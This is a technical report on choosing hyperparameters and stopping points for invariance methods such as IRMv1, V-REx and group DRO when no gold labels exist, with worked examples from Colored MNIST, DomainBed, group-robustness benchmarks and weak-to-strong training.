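# Choosing hyperparameters and stopping points for invariance methods when no gold labels are available

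## The settings to be chosen and the labels that are missing

Invariance methods are machine-learning techniques that train one model on data from several sources, called environments or domains, so that it relies on patterns that hold in all of them rather than only some. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the aim with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows in a photo collection stand on green pasture and most camels on sand, so a network can score well by recognising the landscape but then fail on a cow at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one and 90% from the other. An invariance method pushes the network towards using shape, because the link between cows and grass differs between the countries and the link between cows and their shape does not.

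All these methods have settings, most importantly the weight on invariance and when to stop training. Developers usually choose them by testing trained models against correct labels from the environment where the model will be used. Sometimes nobody has such labels, as is expected in weak-to-strong training, where a capable model learns from supervisors less reliable than it could become. Developers then have to choose the settings another way.

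### Candidates and how to choose among them

Training a neural network adjusts its many numerical values, called parameters, in small steps that lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels in the training data. The network's risk in an environment is its average loss there. A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer chooses and these steps do not change, such as the learning rate (the size of each step) or the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that many papers call an L2 penalty. Developers also save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints. A run of 10,000 steps with a checkpoint every 500 steps yields twenty of them. Early stopping means ending the run, or going back to a checkpoint, while the training loss is still falling.

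Training loss is a poor guide to these choices, because a large network can lower it by memorising the training examples. So the developer sets some labelled examples aside as a validation set, trains on the rest, and keeps the model that scores best on the validation set. A separate test set is used only to measure the final result. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses the term model selection for the choice of hyperparameters, checkpoints and architecture variants. It argues that model selection is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, because any parameter could be treated as a hyperparameter.

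A candidate is one model trained with one setting and stopped at one time, so five penalty strengths with twenty checkpoints each give a hundred candidates. A selection rule is a procedure for picking one candidate, together with the data it can use. A gold label is a label trusted to be correct. Oracle selection picks the candidate with the highest accuracy on gold labels from the target environment, where the model will be used. The selection regret of any other rule is the best available candidate's accuracy on those labels minus the accuracy of the candidate the rule picks.

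### Weak-to-strong training

At the AI company OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built an experiment to mimic a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. A small language model stands in for the people. The researchers first fine-tune it on gold labels (fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text) and have it label a fresh set of examples. These are the weak labels, and some of them are wrong. Then they fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on the weak labels. Finally they fine-tune another copy of the larger model on gold labels, to find out how well it could have done with perfect supervision. They call this last result the ceiling, and they measure the student by the performance gap recovered:

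PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the ceiling model 80% and the student 73%, the student has gained 13 of a possible 20 points, a PGR of 0.65. If the developer instead keeps a later checkpoint from the same run with an accuracy of 68%, PGR drops to 0.40. The selection regret is five points, a quarter of the gap. PGR becomes unstable when the gap is small. With a gap of two points, a one-point error in measuring the student's score changes PGR by 0.5. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with openly available models, left out four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, student and ceiling model all scored above 0.999 out of 1.

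Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when they trained GPT-4 on labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. On reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer, they usually recovered closer to a tenth.

It is somewhat surprising that PGR comes out above zero, because matching the supervisor lowers the student's training loss even where the supervisor is wrong. A student that predicted the supervisor's answer to every question would fit the weak labels perfectly and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues connect this outcome with what earlier theoretical work called the human simulator, a model that reports what a human would say instead of its own best judgement. This report uses the more general term supervisor simulator. Its opposite is a truthful student, which gives the correct answer as far as it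 can, whether or not the supervisor would agree.

Computing PGR requires gold labels for all three of the accuracies it compares. Researchers can use it to evaluate a selection rule in an experiment, but not to select a model in the situation the experiment mimics. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that gold labels will not exist for tasks that people cannot evaluate. They also acknowledge that they checked results against gold labels many times while developing their methods, although they kept their largest model and about half the language tasks out of that process. They treat stopping a run at its best gold-label accuracy as cheating. EleutherAI is stricter here and uses a validation set with only weak labels to decide when to stop training the student.

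### Three objectives and what each leaves open

An objective is the quantity that training lowers. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, pools the data from all m environments. If the environments are equally large, its objective is equivalent to the sum of their risks, R₁ + … + Rₘ. The methods below change that sum.

**Invariant risk minimization** starts from an ideal. The network should turn its inputs into a representation on top of which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. Searching for this directly would mean solving one optimization problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the requirement with a penalty, in a version known as IRMv1:

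Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · gₑ² ], where gₑ is the derivative of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, taken at w = 1

Here e runs over the environments, and Φ is the entire network, from input to output score. The output scores are multiplied by a single number, w, which stays fixed at 1 throughout training, so Arjovsky and colleagues call it a dummy classifier. Raising w would make all the network's answers more confident and lowering it would make them less so, and gₑ measures whether such a change would reduce the risk in environment e. For the usual convex losses, a gₑ of zero means that no rescaling would reduce that risk, as *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) explains. The penalty strength λ can be any number from zero upwards, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

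Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence p, and let aₑ be the share of its answers that match the labels of environment e. With the standard logarithmic loss, gₑ = c·(p − aₑ), where c = ln(p / (1 − p)). The penalty is zero in every environment if all the match rates equal p. It is also zero if p is one half, because c is then zero, so a network that answers fifty-fifty to everything incurs no penalty. Only the ordinary risk term steers training away from that useless solution.

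*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance? (2021)* notes that the practical method differs from the ideal in two ways. It replaces a hard constraint with a penalty, and it uses losses measured on a finite sample because the true risks are unknown. Neither change determines how to set the penalty weight λ.

**The risk variance penalty**, or V-REx, comes from Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. It compares the risks themselves:

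R₁ + … + Rₘ + λ · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

Var is the average squared distance of the risks from their mean, and λ is again the penalty strength (Krueger and colleagues write β). A large λ penalises unequal risks heavily. A model can equalise them by doing worse in the easiest environment, and Krueger and colleagues accept this as part of the design.

**Group distributionally robust optimization**, group DRO for short, lowers the risk of whichever environment is currently worst:

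minimise the largest of R₁, …, Rₘ

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that keeps a weight q for each group of data, with the weights summing to one. At each step, the algorithm takes an example from some group, multiplies that group's weight by exp(η·loss), rescales all the weights, and then updates the network's parameters in proportion to the group's weight. The group step size η controls how quickly weight shifts to the groups with high loss. The algorithm is an invariance method only in a loose sense, because it does not reward equality between groups for its own sake.

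IRMv1 and V-REx need a penalty strength λ and a step at which to switch the penalty on, because a strong penalty at the start drives the network towards a constant answer before it has learned anything useful. Krueger and colleagues call the schedule of the penalty critically important. In one comparison they drew 340 random combinations of penalty strength (100 to 1,000,000), switch-on step (50 to 250), run length (201 to 601 steps), learning rate, weight decay and network width. DomainBed, the benchmark of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, sets λ to 100 and switches the penalty on at step 500 by default, and its search range for λ covers six powers of ten. Its default group step size is 0.01, but the range in the paper's table of settings is a hundred times higher than the one in its sample code. Such a mismatch is easy to overlook when nobody has a firm expectation of the right value.

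Group DRO can fail unless weight decay or stopping time is chosen well. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men form a small group. With the usual weight decay of 0.0001, group DRO's accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%, the same as for ordinary training. Raising the weight decay to 0.1 increased it to 86.7%, and stopping after a single pass through the data, at the usual weight decay, increased it to 88.3%. These changes help because a network that fits all its training examples perfectly has no worst group left in the training data for group DRO to improve. To compare methods fairly, they then searched over both settings and picked the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data with correct labels.

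Ordinary training should always be a candidate. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) repeats a finding that has held up for years, that methods built on the IRMv1 penalty often fail to beat a well-tuned ordinary model.

### Supervisors as environments

These objectives can be applied to weak-to-strong training by treating each supervisor as an environment. All supervisors label the same inputs, so only the labels differ between environments. Krueger and colleagues would call this concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels, rather than covariate shift, a change in the inputs. The hope is that the supervisors' labels all reflect the truth but contain different mistakes, so a pattern that holds across all supervisors is more likely to be the true one.

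We can check that hope by hand with an invented example. Supervisors A and B each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. A is wrong on 10 and B on 20, including 2 that both get wrong. The table compares three possible students, using the share of mismatched labels as the risk.

| Student | Mismatches with A | Mismatches with B | Total | Variance of the two rates | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
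| Truthful, right on all 100 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.0025 | 20 |
| Copy of A | 0 | 26 | 26 | 0.0169 | 26 |
| Right except where A and B are both wrong | 8 | 18 | 26 | 0.0025 | 18 |

Ordinary training would rank the copy of A above the truthful student, with 26 mismatches to 30. Group DRO reverses this order, as hoped, because the copy does badly against B. V-REx also reverses it, but only if λ exceeds about 2.8, so the setting matters. The student in the bottom row makes only the shared errors, the mistakes that both supervisors make on the same inputs. Its total is lower than the truthful student's, its variance is the same and its worst case is better, so it beats the truthful student under V-REx at every λ and under group DRO. With two shared errors it is 98% accurate. Each further shared error lowers its accuracy by one percentage point and adds two mismatches to its lead.

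Supervisors with unequal error rates cause a separate problem. The truthful student's two risks differ because B is wrong more often than A, and V-REx penalizes the student for that difference. Krueger and colleagues found the same weakness in synthetic regression tasks, where V-REx performed poorly when the amount of label noise varied between environments. Subtracting an estimate of each environment's noise did not fix this. Invariant risk minimization did better in those tasks because it only requires the average label for a given representation to be the same everywhere, and the noise changed the spread of the labels without changing their average. But wrong answers to yes-or-no questions do change the average. In the formula above, the truthful student has match rates of 0.9 and 0.8, and no single level of confidence can equal both.

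"Invariant Risk Minimization" ends with a dialogue that addresses the underlying assumption. One of two fictional students argues that predicting human annotations is a stable problem if the annotation process is nearly deterministic and shared across environments. But with several weak supervisors, the annotation process changes from one environment to the next.

### Three situations compared

Domain generalization is the problem of training on some environments and doing well in a new one from which no data is available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that model selection is harder there than in ordinary learning, because no validation set follows the test distribution. Weak-to-strong training instead lacks gold labels.

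| | Ordinary learning | Domain generalization | Weak-to-strong training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Correct | Correct, from several source environments | Weak, with errors in unknown places |
| Validation labels | Correct, from the right distribution | Correct, from source environments only | Weak, often with the same errors as the training labels |
| What is missing | Nothing essential | Labels from the target environment, and usually its inputs | Any label known to be correct |
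| What a validation score measures | Accuracy in use | Accuracy in the source environments | Agreement with supervisors |

Weak-to-strong training is easier than domain generalization in one respect, since the developer often has plenty of unlabelled inputs of the relevant kind. But correct labels matter more, and a developer facing domain generalization has them for the source environments. The developer can hold one of these back and use it to test how well the network handles a new environment. In the cow example, a network that relies on grass will do badly on held-back photographs of cows at the seaside, and the developer will notice because those photographs are correctly labelled. Arjovsky and colleagues chose λ for their synthetic tests in a similar way, using one of their three training environments. Such a test may be a poor match for the real change of environment, but its score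 at least measures how many answers are correct.

Validation on weak labels measures a student's agreement with its supervisor rather than its accuracy. If a single supervisor is right 80% of the time, a perfect simulator of it scores 100% on its held-out labels, while a perfectly truthful student scores 80%. More weak labels would only make the measurement of agreement more precise. Holding out one supervisor for validation does not solve this, because its labels are also of unknown quality. Where its errors coincide with those of the other supervisors, a student that has learned those errors scores higher than a truthful one.

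EleutherAI reached a similar view on practical grounds. Its results varied so much between tasks and model sizes that developers could not assume good generalization, and it concluded that checking for it requires a signal more reliable than naive human supervision. A developer without such a signal can still base a selection rule on agreement between supervisors, a candidate's behaviour on unlabelled inputs, the course of training, or settings that worked on other tasks. For any such rule, the developer must first establish whether it ranks a truthful student above a supervisor simulator.

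## How much invariance methods gain from tuning on target labels

Researchers who study domain generalization usually have labels from the target environment but keep them out of training, so they can compare models chosen with and without those labels. On most image datasets, choosing with the labels raises accuracy by one or two percentage points. The gain is much larger on Colored MNIST, a synthetic dataset.

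### Colored MNIST by hand

Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST from images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. They flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a network that recognises every digit from its shape matches the label only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

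Suppose a developer has two candidate models, one that predicts from colour and one that predicts from shape, and validates both on held-out examples pooled from the two training environments.

| Candidate | First training environment | Second training environment | Pooled validation score | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

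The developer picks the colour model, which gives a selection regret of 65 points. More validation examples would only confirm this choice. Adding a candidate that uses both cues would not help either, because colour is the more reliable cue in the pooled data. The best guess therefore follows colour whenever the two cues disagree, and accuracy stays at 85%. Holding out one whole training environment also fails. A colour model scores 90% when the first environment is held out and 80% when the second is, which again averages 85%.

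The wrong candidate wins here for much the same reason that a supervisor simulator beats a truthful student on weak labels.

### DomainBed and its three selection rules

By 2020, papers on domain generalization chose hyperparameters by different rules, and some did not explain how they chose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods under the same conditions. The first release had seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including ordinary training, invariant risk minimization and group DRO. For each dataset, they held out one domain at a time and trained on the others, trying twenty random hyperparameter settings per algorithm. They set aside 20% of each domain's data for choosing among the settings. They ran the entire study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

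They compared oracle selection with two rules that use no target labels. Source validation pools held-out examples from all the training domains and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them, which makes sense if the target examples follow a similar distribution. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains several networks with each hyperparameter setting, leaving out a different training domain each time and testing the network on that domain. The developer then picks the setting with the best average accuracy and retrains with it on all the training domains. This assumes that the training and target domains are drawn from the same wider population of domains.

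A developer with unlimited access to target labels could simply train on them, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited the oracle to twenty queries per algorithm, one for the final checkpoint of each hyperparameter setting. Even with this limit, they did not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark a method. Oracle scores can be too high because selection uses data from the target domain, or too low because the limit leaves few candidates to choose from.

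They recommended that whoever proposes an algorithm also specify how to select its hyperparameters, because the algorithm is incomplete without that. They also recommended that researchers who report oracle results label them as such and state how they limited access to the target domain.

The table gives their results on Colored MNIST, in percent, with each of the three domains as the target in turn.

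| Selection rule | Method | Target with 90% colour agreement | Target with 80% | Target with 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | Ordinary training | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Source validation | Invariant risk minimization | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Ordinary training | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Invariant risk minimization | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
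| Oracle | Ordinary training | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Oracle | Invariant risk minimization | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

In the source validation rows, both methods average just below the 53.3% that the arithmetic predicts. When the target is the 90% domain, the training domains are the 80% and 10% ones. Colour agrees with the label in only 45% of their pooled examples, so source validation picks the shape model, which scores about 75% on the target. The same happens when the 80% domain is the target. Source validation picks the colour model only when the 10% domain is the target.

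Leave-one-domain-out does worse, probably because there are only three domains, so each network in the validation stage trains on just one. With the 90% domain as the target again, a network trained only on the 80% domain learns to follow colour and gets 10% on the reversed domain. A network trained only on the reversed domain learns the opposite colour rule and gets 20% on the 80% domain. A setting that trains well therefore averages 15%, while a setting so bad that the network just guesses averages 50% and gets chosen. That would explain why the chosen models score just under 50% on the first two targets. An invariance penalty can do little at this stage because it works by comparing domains, and each network trains on only one.

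Tuning on target labels improves invariant risk minimization by 18.4 points and ordinary training by 6.5. Nearly all of both gains comes from the reversed domain, where ordinary training still does worse than chance even with this tuning. The two methods are about equal when tuned on source validation data, but invariant risk minimization leads by 11.7 points when tuned on target labels (the oracle rows), so whether it appears to help depends on which tuning results a reader sees.

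### Smaller gains on real images

Five of the DomainBed datasets consist of real images, such as photographs, sketches and clip art. Averaged over these five, oracle selection raises the accuracy of ordinary training from 63.8% to 65.3%, group DRO from 61.8% to 63.9% and invariant risk minimization from 62.5% to 63.2%. Ordinary training has the highest average of the three with or without oracle selection. The largest gains are on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations, where ordinary training rises from 47.2% to 52.7% and group DRO from 47.0% to 53.1%. In a few cases, oracle selection slightly lowers accuracy. Invariant risk minimization drops from 78.1% to 77.1% on the photo collection VLCS, which can happen when oracle selection is limited to final checkpoints.

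When tuned on target labels, invariant risk minimization averages 69.2% over all seven datasets, against 68.9% for ordinary training, but it leads only because of Colored MNIST. Over the other six datasets, it trails by almost two points.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST is probably the only one of the seven datasets where the relation between images and labels changes from domain to domain. Using supervisors as environments produces the same concept shift, so in this respect weak-to-strong training is closer to Colored MNIST than to the photo datasets. The size of the effect depends on how predictable the supervisors' mistakes are, and DomainBed has no data on that.

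### The same gap in group robustness

Group robustness means training a model to do well on every group within a dataset, not only on average. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and these labels are expensive to collect. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) proposed *Just Train Twice* (JTT), which trains without these labels. JTT trains an ordinary model for a limited number of passes through the data and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model with those examples repeated many times.

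They tested it on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and on the celebrity photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used. Waterbirds on land, a rare combination, were sixteen times as common among the first model's mistakes as in the training data.

JTT still has settings to choose, including the length of the first training run and the number of repetitions. Liu and colleagues tuned it twice, once for average accuracy on the validation set and once for accuracy on the worst group. They did the same for CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure, two other methods that train without group labels. CVaR DRO minimises the loss on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the biased model. The table shows test accuracy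 on the worst group.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Celebrities, tuned for average | Celebrities, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

The choice of validation score changes the result by between 14 and 53 points. Ordinary training reached 72.6% and 47.2% when tuned for the worst group. All three methods fall below those figures when tuned for average accuracy, but this comparison favors ordinary training because it had the better tuning.

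The developer has correct class labels in both cases and lacks only the group labels. Average accuracy is a poor guide because the group that matters is tiny. Blond men make up 0.9% of the celebrity training photographs. If their share of the validation set is similar, a model that misclassifies 40 more of every 100 blond men loses less than 0.4 percentage points of average accuracy, and a small improvement on the other groups offsets the loss. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker weight decay and longer training. Sagawa and colleagues had already found that group DRO depends on both the strength of weight decay and the length of training.

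Tuning does not require many group labels. JTT reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 examples), but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. Very small groups make the score unreliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a validation set with two minority examples, where a long hyperparameter search can find a model that gets both right by luck. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) recommends tuning on the overall loss when validation data is scarce, because the worst-group loss is then too noisy.

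Published comparisons do not always make clear which labels were used for tuning. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) lists Learning from Failure among the methods that need no group labels for training or validation, with worst-group accuracies of 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on the celebrity photographs. Liu and colleagues obtained those figures by tuning for the worst group, and got only 44.1% and 24.4% without validation group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) is clearer about JTT, which it puts in a separate class of methods that rely on group labels for validation.

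### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Papers still commonly use target information to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints. *PEER pressure* (2025), which studies domain generalization from a single source, tunes its hyperparameters on the test data. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) picks every method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, including for methods meant to work without group labels.

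Researchers who have measured the gap again still find one. In *HAROOD*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2025) compared sixteen methods, including V-REx and group DRO, on recognising people's activities from body-worn sensors. Oracle selection beat source validation by nearly two points, and the methods ranked in much the same order under both. The researchers did not set aside separate target data for selection, so their oracle figure is somewhat optimistic.

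*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) reports a much larger benchmark of the same task on smartphones, with more than 410,000 experiments, and examines only the choice of checkpoint within a run. With source validation, the best combinations of changes to the initial weights, architecture and training objective gained 2.3 points over ordinary training when the target was a dataset collected elsewhere, and 2.0 points when it was a new position of the phone on the body. With the oracle, the gains were 4.3 and 7.6 points. Source validation therefore delivered about half of the available gain in the first case and a quarter in the second. The oracle figures are again somewhat inflated, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

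The gap is smaller in Zaveri (2026), *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, which measured the target accuracy of all 64 candidates in each of eight image tasks. Mean selection regret was 0.9 points for source validation and 2.1 for leave-one-domain-out. The best candidate beat the median by 2.8 to 9.5 points, so source validation achieved most of the possible improvement over the median candidate.

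Zaveri then used these results to design a new rule, which shortlists sixteen candidates by source validation and picks the one with the highest accuracy on held-out domains after a deduction for unevenness. On fourteen new tasks, the rule gained 0.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.0. Its pick always had a better held-out-domain score than source validation's pick, but did better on the target in only five of the fourteen tasks. All the candidates came from ordinary training, so these results provide little evidence about how to choose a penalty strength.

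Validation group labels do not always help as much as they helped JTT. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* reports that a method called BAM has almost the same worst-group accuracy with and without them on two text datasets (71.2% and 70.8% on one, 79.3% both times on the other). The paper's own method reached 92.2% on Waterbirds without group labels. When group labels are unavailable, it uses worst-class accuracy for selection. Worst-class accuracy is easier to compute than worst-group accuracy, but it still requires correct class labels, which a developer with only weak supervisors does not have.

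### Whether a good candidate exists

On Colored MNIST, it is reasonable to read the oracle results as showing that invariance training works and only the selection fails. Choosing one network out of twenty gives at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the target labels, which is far too little to teach a network to read digits. The networks must have learned to use shape during training. With the same twenty tries, ordinary training reached only 30.0% in the reversed domain, against 65.2% for invariant risk minimization, so the penalty accounts for much of the gain.

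Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, found something similar with a different setup. They trained classifiers on features from a fixed, pretrained image model and validated them on colour environments held out of training. Invariant risk minimization scored 59.9%, V-REx 54.8% and ordinary training 17.0%. The result did not carry over to Waterbirds, where they validated with group labels. Invariant risk minimization reached a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% and V-REx 48.3%, both below ordinary training at 52.7%. Group DRO, which had the four groups during training, reached 79.8%. Good validation labels help only if the method has produced a good model to select, and success on one dataset is weak evidence that it will produce one on another.

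Even when a good candidate exists, the training data may not show which one it is. In the Colored MNIST example, the colour model is the right choice for any target where colour agrees with the label more than 75% of the time, and the shape model is right below that, but the two training environments are the same in both cases. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. If two saved models disagree on even one input, no rule based only on source data is guaranteed to pick the most accurate model for every possible target, because it is possible to construct two targets that favour different models. A rule can still do well if it uses what the developer knows about how the target differs from the sources, but its success then depends on that knowledge being right.

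In weak-to-strong training, there may be no good candidate to select. DomainBed's training labels were correct or, in Colored MNIST, wrong at random, but weak supervisors may make the same errors as each other. An oracle experiment could show whether any student avoided those errors, but only on a task that has gold labels.

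## Validating on held-out labels from one weak supervisor

The simplest selection rule without gold labels is to hold out some of the supervisor's labels and pick the candidate that matches them most often. EleutherAI uses this rule to decide when to stop training its students, and *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) uses it to tune its classifiers because clean labels would take manual work. Some studies find the rule nearly as good as validation on correct labels, while others find it no better than choosing settings at random. This difference depends mostly on whether the student can predict the supervisor's mistakes from the input.

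### What weak accuracy measures

On a yes-or-no task, a candidate has true accuracy a, and one supervisor with error rate η labels a large held-out set. The candidate's weak accuracy is the share of the supervisor's labels it matches. Because there are only two possible answers, the candidate matches a label when it and the supervisor are both right or both wrong.

If the two made their errors independently, both would be right on a(1−η) of the items and both wrong on (1−a)η. The covariance c measures the departure from independence. It is the share of items that both get right, minus a(1−η). Since a and η are fixed, any increase in the share that both get right comes with an equal increase in the share that both get wrong, so c counts twice:

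weak accuracy = [a(1−η) + c] + [(1−a)η + c] = η + a(1−2η) + 2c

The first term, η, is the score of a candidate that is always wrong, because it still matches the supervisor's errors. The second term is the candidate's true accuracy, scaled down. With η = 0.2, a ten-point difference in true accuracy becomes six points of weak accuracy, and with η = 0.4 it becomes only two. The third term raises the score of a candidate that is right and wrong on the same items as the supervisor, whatever the reason.

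If c is zero for every candidate and η is below one half, weak accuracy increases linearly with true accuracy, so the candidates are ranked correctly. The developer only needs more held-out labels to detect the differences between them. The number needed grows roughly as 1/(1−2η)², so it is nearly three times as large at η = 0.2 as at η = 0, and 25 times as large at η = 0.4.

The ranking can reverse when c differs between candidates. The table shows four possible students of a supervisor that is wrong 20% of the time.

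| Student | True accuracy a | Covariance c | Weak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Truthful, with independent errors | 0.95 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Partial imitator | 0.80 | 0.045 | 0.77 |
| Supervisor simulator | 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The simulator is right exactly when the supervisor is, so c takes its largest possible value, η(1−η) = 0.16. A developer who chooses between the simulator and the truthful student by weak accuracy picks the simulator and loses 15 points of true accuracy. Weak accuracy can mislead even with much less imitation. A student with 80% accuracy and independent errors would repeat 20% of the supervisor's mistakes. The partial imitator repeats 42.5% of them, which is enough to tie in weak accuracy with a student that is 15 points more accurate.

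True accuracy and weak accuracy score the student identically on items the supervisor labelled correctly, and oppositely on items it labelled wrongly. Suppose a stronger invariance penalty makes the student right on another tenth of the supervisor's mistakes and changes nothing else. With η = 0.2, true accuracy rises by two percentage points and weak accuracy falls by two. Selecting by weak accuracy would therefore favour the weaker penalty, even though the stronger one does what it is meant to do.

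### Random errors

If the supervisor's errors are random flips, they cannot be predicted from the input. A network can memorise the flipped labels in its training set, but this does not help it predict the flips in the held-out set, so c stays near zero there. Memorising also tends to make the network less accurate on new inputs. Its weak accuracy then falls along with its true accuracy, so the developer can see that training has gone on too long.

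Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, give a theoretical justification for this practice. They assume that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class, and that within each class the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one. Then a perfect classifier has the highest possible weak accuracy, 1−η. They also show that, with 99% probability, the weak accuracy measured on 1,000 held-out labels exceeds a given classifier's real weak accuracy by at most 4.8 points. They call this bound very tight, but at η = 0.2, 4.8 points of weak accuracy correspond to eight points of true accuracy.

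The theorem guarantees that a perfect classifier ranks first, but not that imperfect ones are ranked correctly. The ranking can be wrong when some errors are much more common than others, as in medical diagnosis. Tjandra and Wiens (2023), in *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, give the example of cardiovascular disease, which doctors are more likely to miss in women than in men. Suppose that half of all patients have a disease, and that the supervisor misses 40% of the sick and wrongly diagnoses 10% of the healthy. One candidate recognises every sick patient and 80% of the healthy ones, which gives it a true accuracy of 90% and a weak accuracy of 67%. Another recognises 75% of the sick and all of the healthy. Its true accuracy is only 87.5%, but its weak accuracy is higher, at 72.5%, because it errs in the same direction as the supervisor.

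Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, derive the weak-accuracy formula for any number of classes. They prove that weak accuracy is certain to pick the best model from every possible set of candidates only if the error rate is the same for every input, all wrong labels are equally likely, and the correct label is the most common one. They therefore expected early stopping on noisy labels to do badly under most other kinds of error.

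One study trained neural networks on ten image datasets with artificial label errors, using six loss functions, and stopped each run when accuracy on noisy validation labels had not improved for ten passes through the data. In 93% of the combinations, this matched or beat stopping on clean labels. With the standard loss on the original, uncoloured MNIST digits, the network reached 88.4% accuracy when stopped on noisy labels, 88.3% when stopped on clean ones and 34.2% without early stopping.

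The 93% figure is somewhat generous because it includes any result whose uncertainty range overlaps with that of clean stopping. In one such result, noisy stopping averaged 53.9% against 75.1% for clean stopping, but its three runs differed so much that the ranges still overlapped. Eight of the ten datasets also had label errors that depended only on the true class, so the network could not predict which individual labels were wrong.

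Toner and Storkey found that selecting by weak accuracy clearly failed for decision trees, which classify an example by a sequence of simple tests. When they mislabelled 42% of the examples, always replacing a given class with the same wrong one, choosing the tree's depth by weak accuracy lowered true accuracy by 18 points. For a neural network trained on the same data, weak and true accuracy peaked at almost the same time. They conclude that their theory does not yet explain why selecting by weak accuracy works so well for neural networks.

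Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* how much the choice of checkpoint lowers accuracy. The table shows some of their results on images of nine kinds of tissue, as true accuracy in percent. In the rows marked "plausible", a wrong label is usually a class to which a trained network assigns a high probability for that image. T-Revision estimates how often each class is mistaken for every other class and corrects for these errors.

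| Label errors | Training method | Best checkpoint | Checkpoint picked on noisy labels | Average of last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, random | Ordinary | 93.8 | 93.0 | 52.3 |
| 50%, plausible | Ordinary | 76.6 | 76.3 | 56.5 |
| 50%, plausible | T-Revision | 74.1 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| 90%, random | Ordinary | 13.4 | 9.7 | 10.2 |

Validation can work with half the labels wrong because the random errors are spread over eight other classes, so the correct label is still by far the most common. In a yes-or-no task, the same error rate would make weak accuracy useless. The plausible errors are also easier to deal with than they look, because Ma and colleagues drew each image's chance of being mislabelled at random. A network could therefore learn which wrong label to expect, but not which images had one.

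Real people's errors are a harder test. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, tuned 13 training methods on labels from crowdworkers, people paid to label data online. They used 35 variants of five datasets and tried 50 settings per method. Settings chosen on the noisy labels clearly beat the default settings and came relatively close to settings chosen on true labels. This is encouraging, but between 20 and 203 people labelled each dataset, and mistakes that differ from person to person partly cancel out, while a single supervisor's habitual mistakes do not. Herde and colleagues also compare the selection rules by average rank over all 35 variants, which reveals little about how the rules did on the variants with the worst labels.

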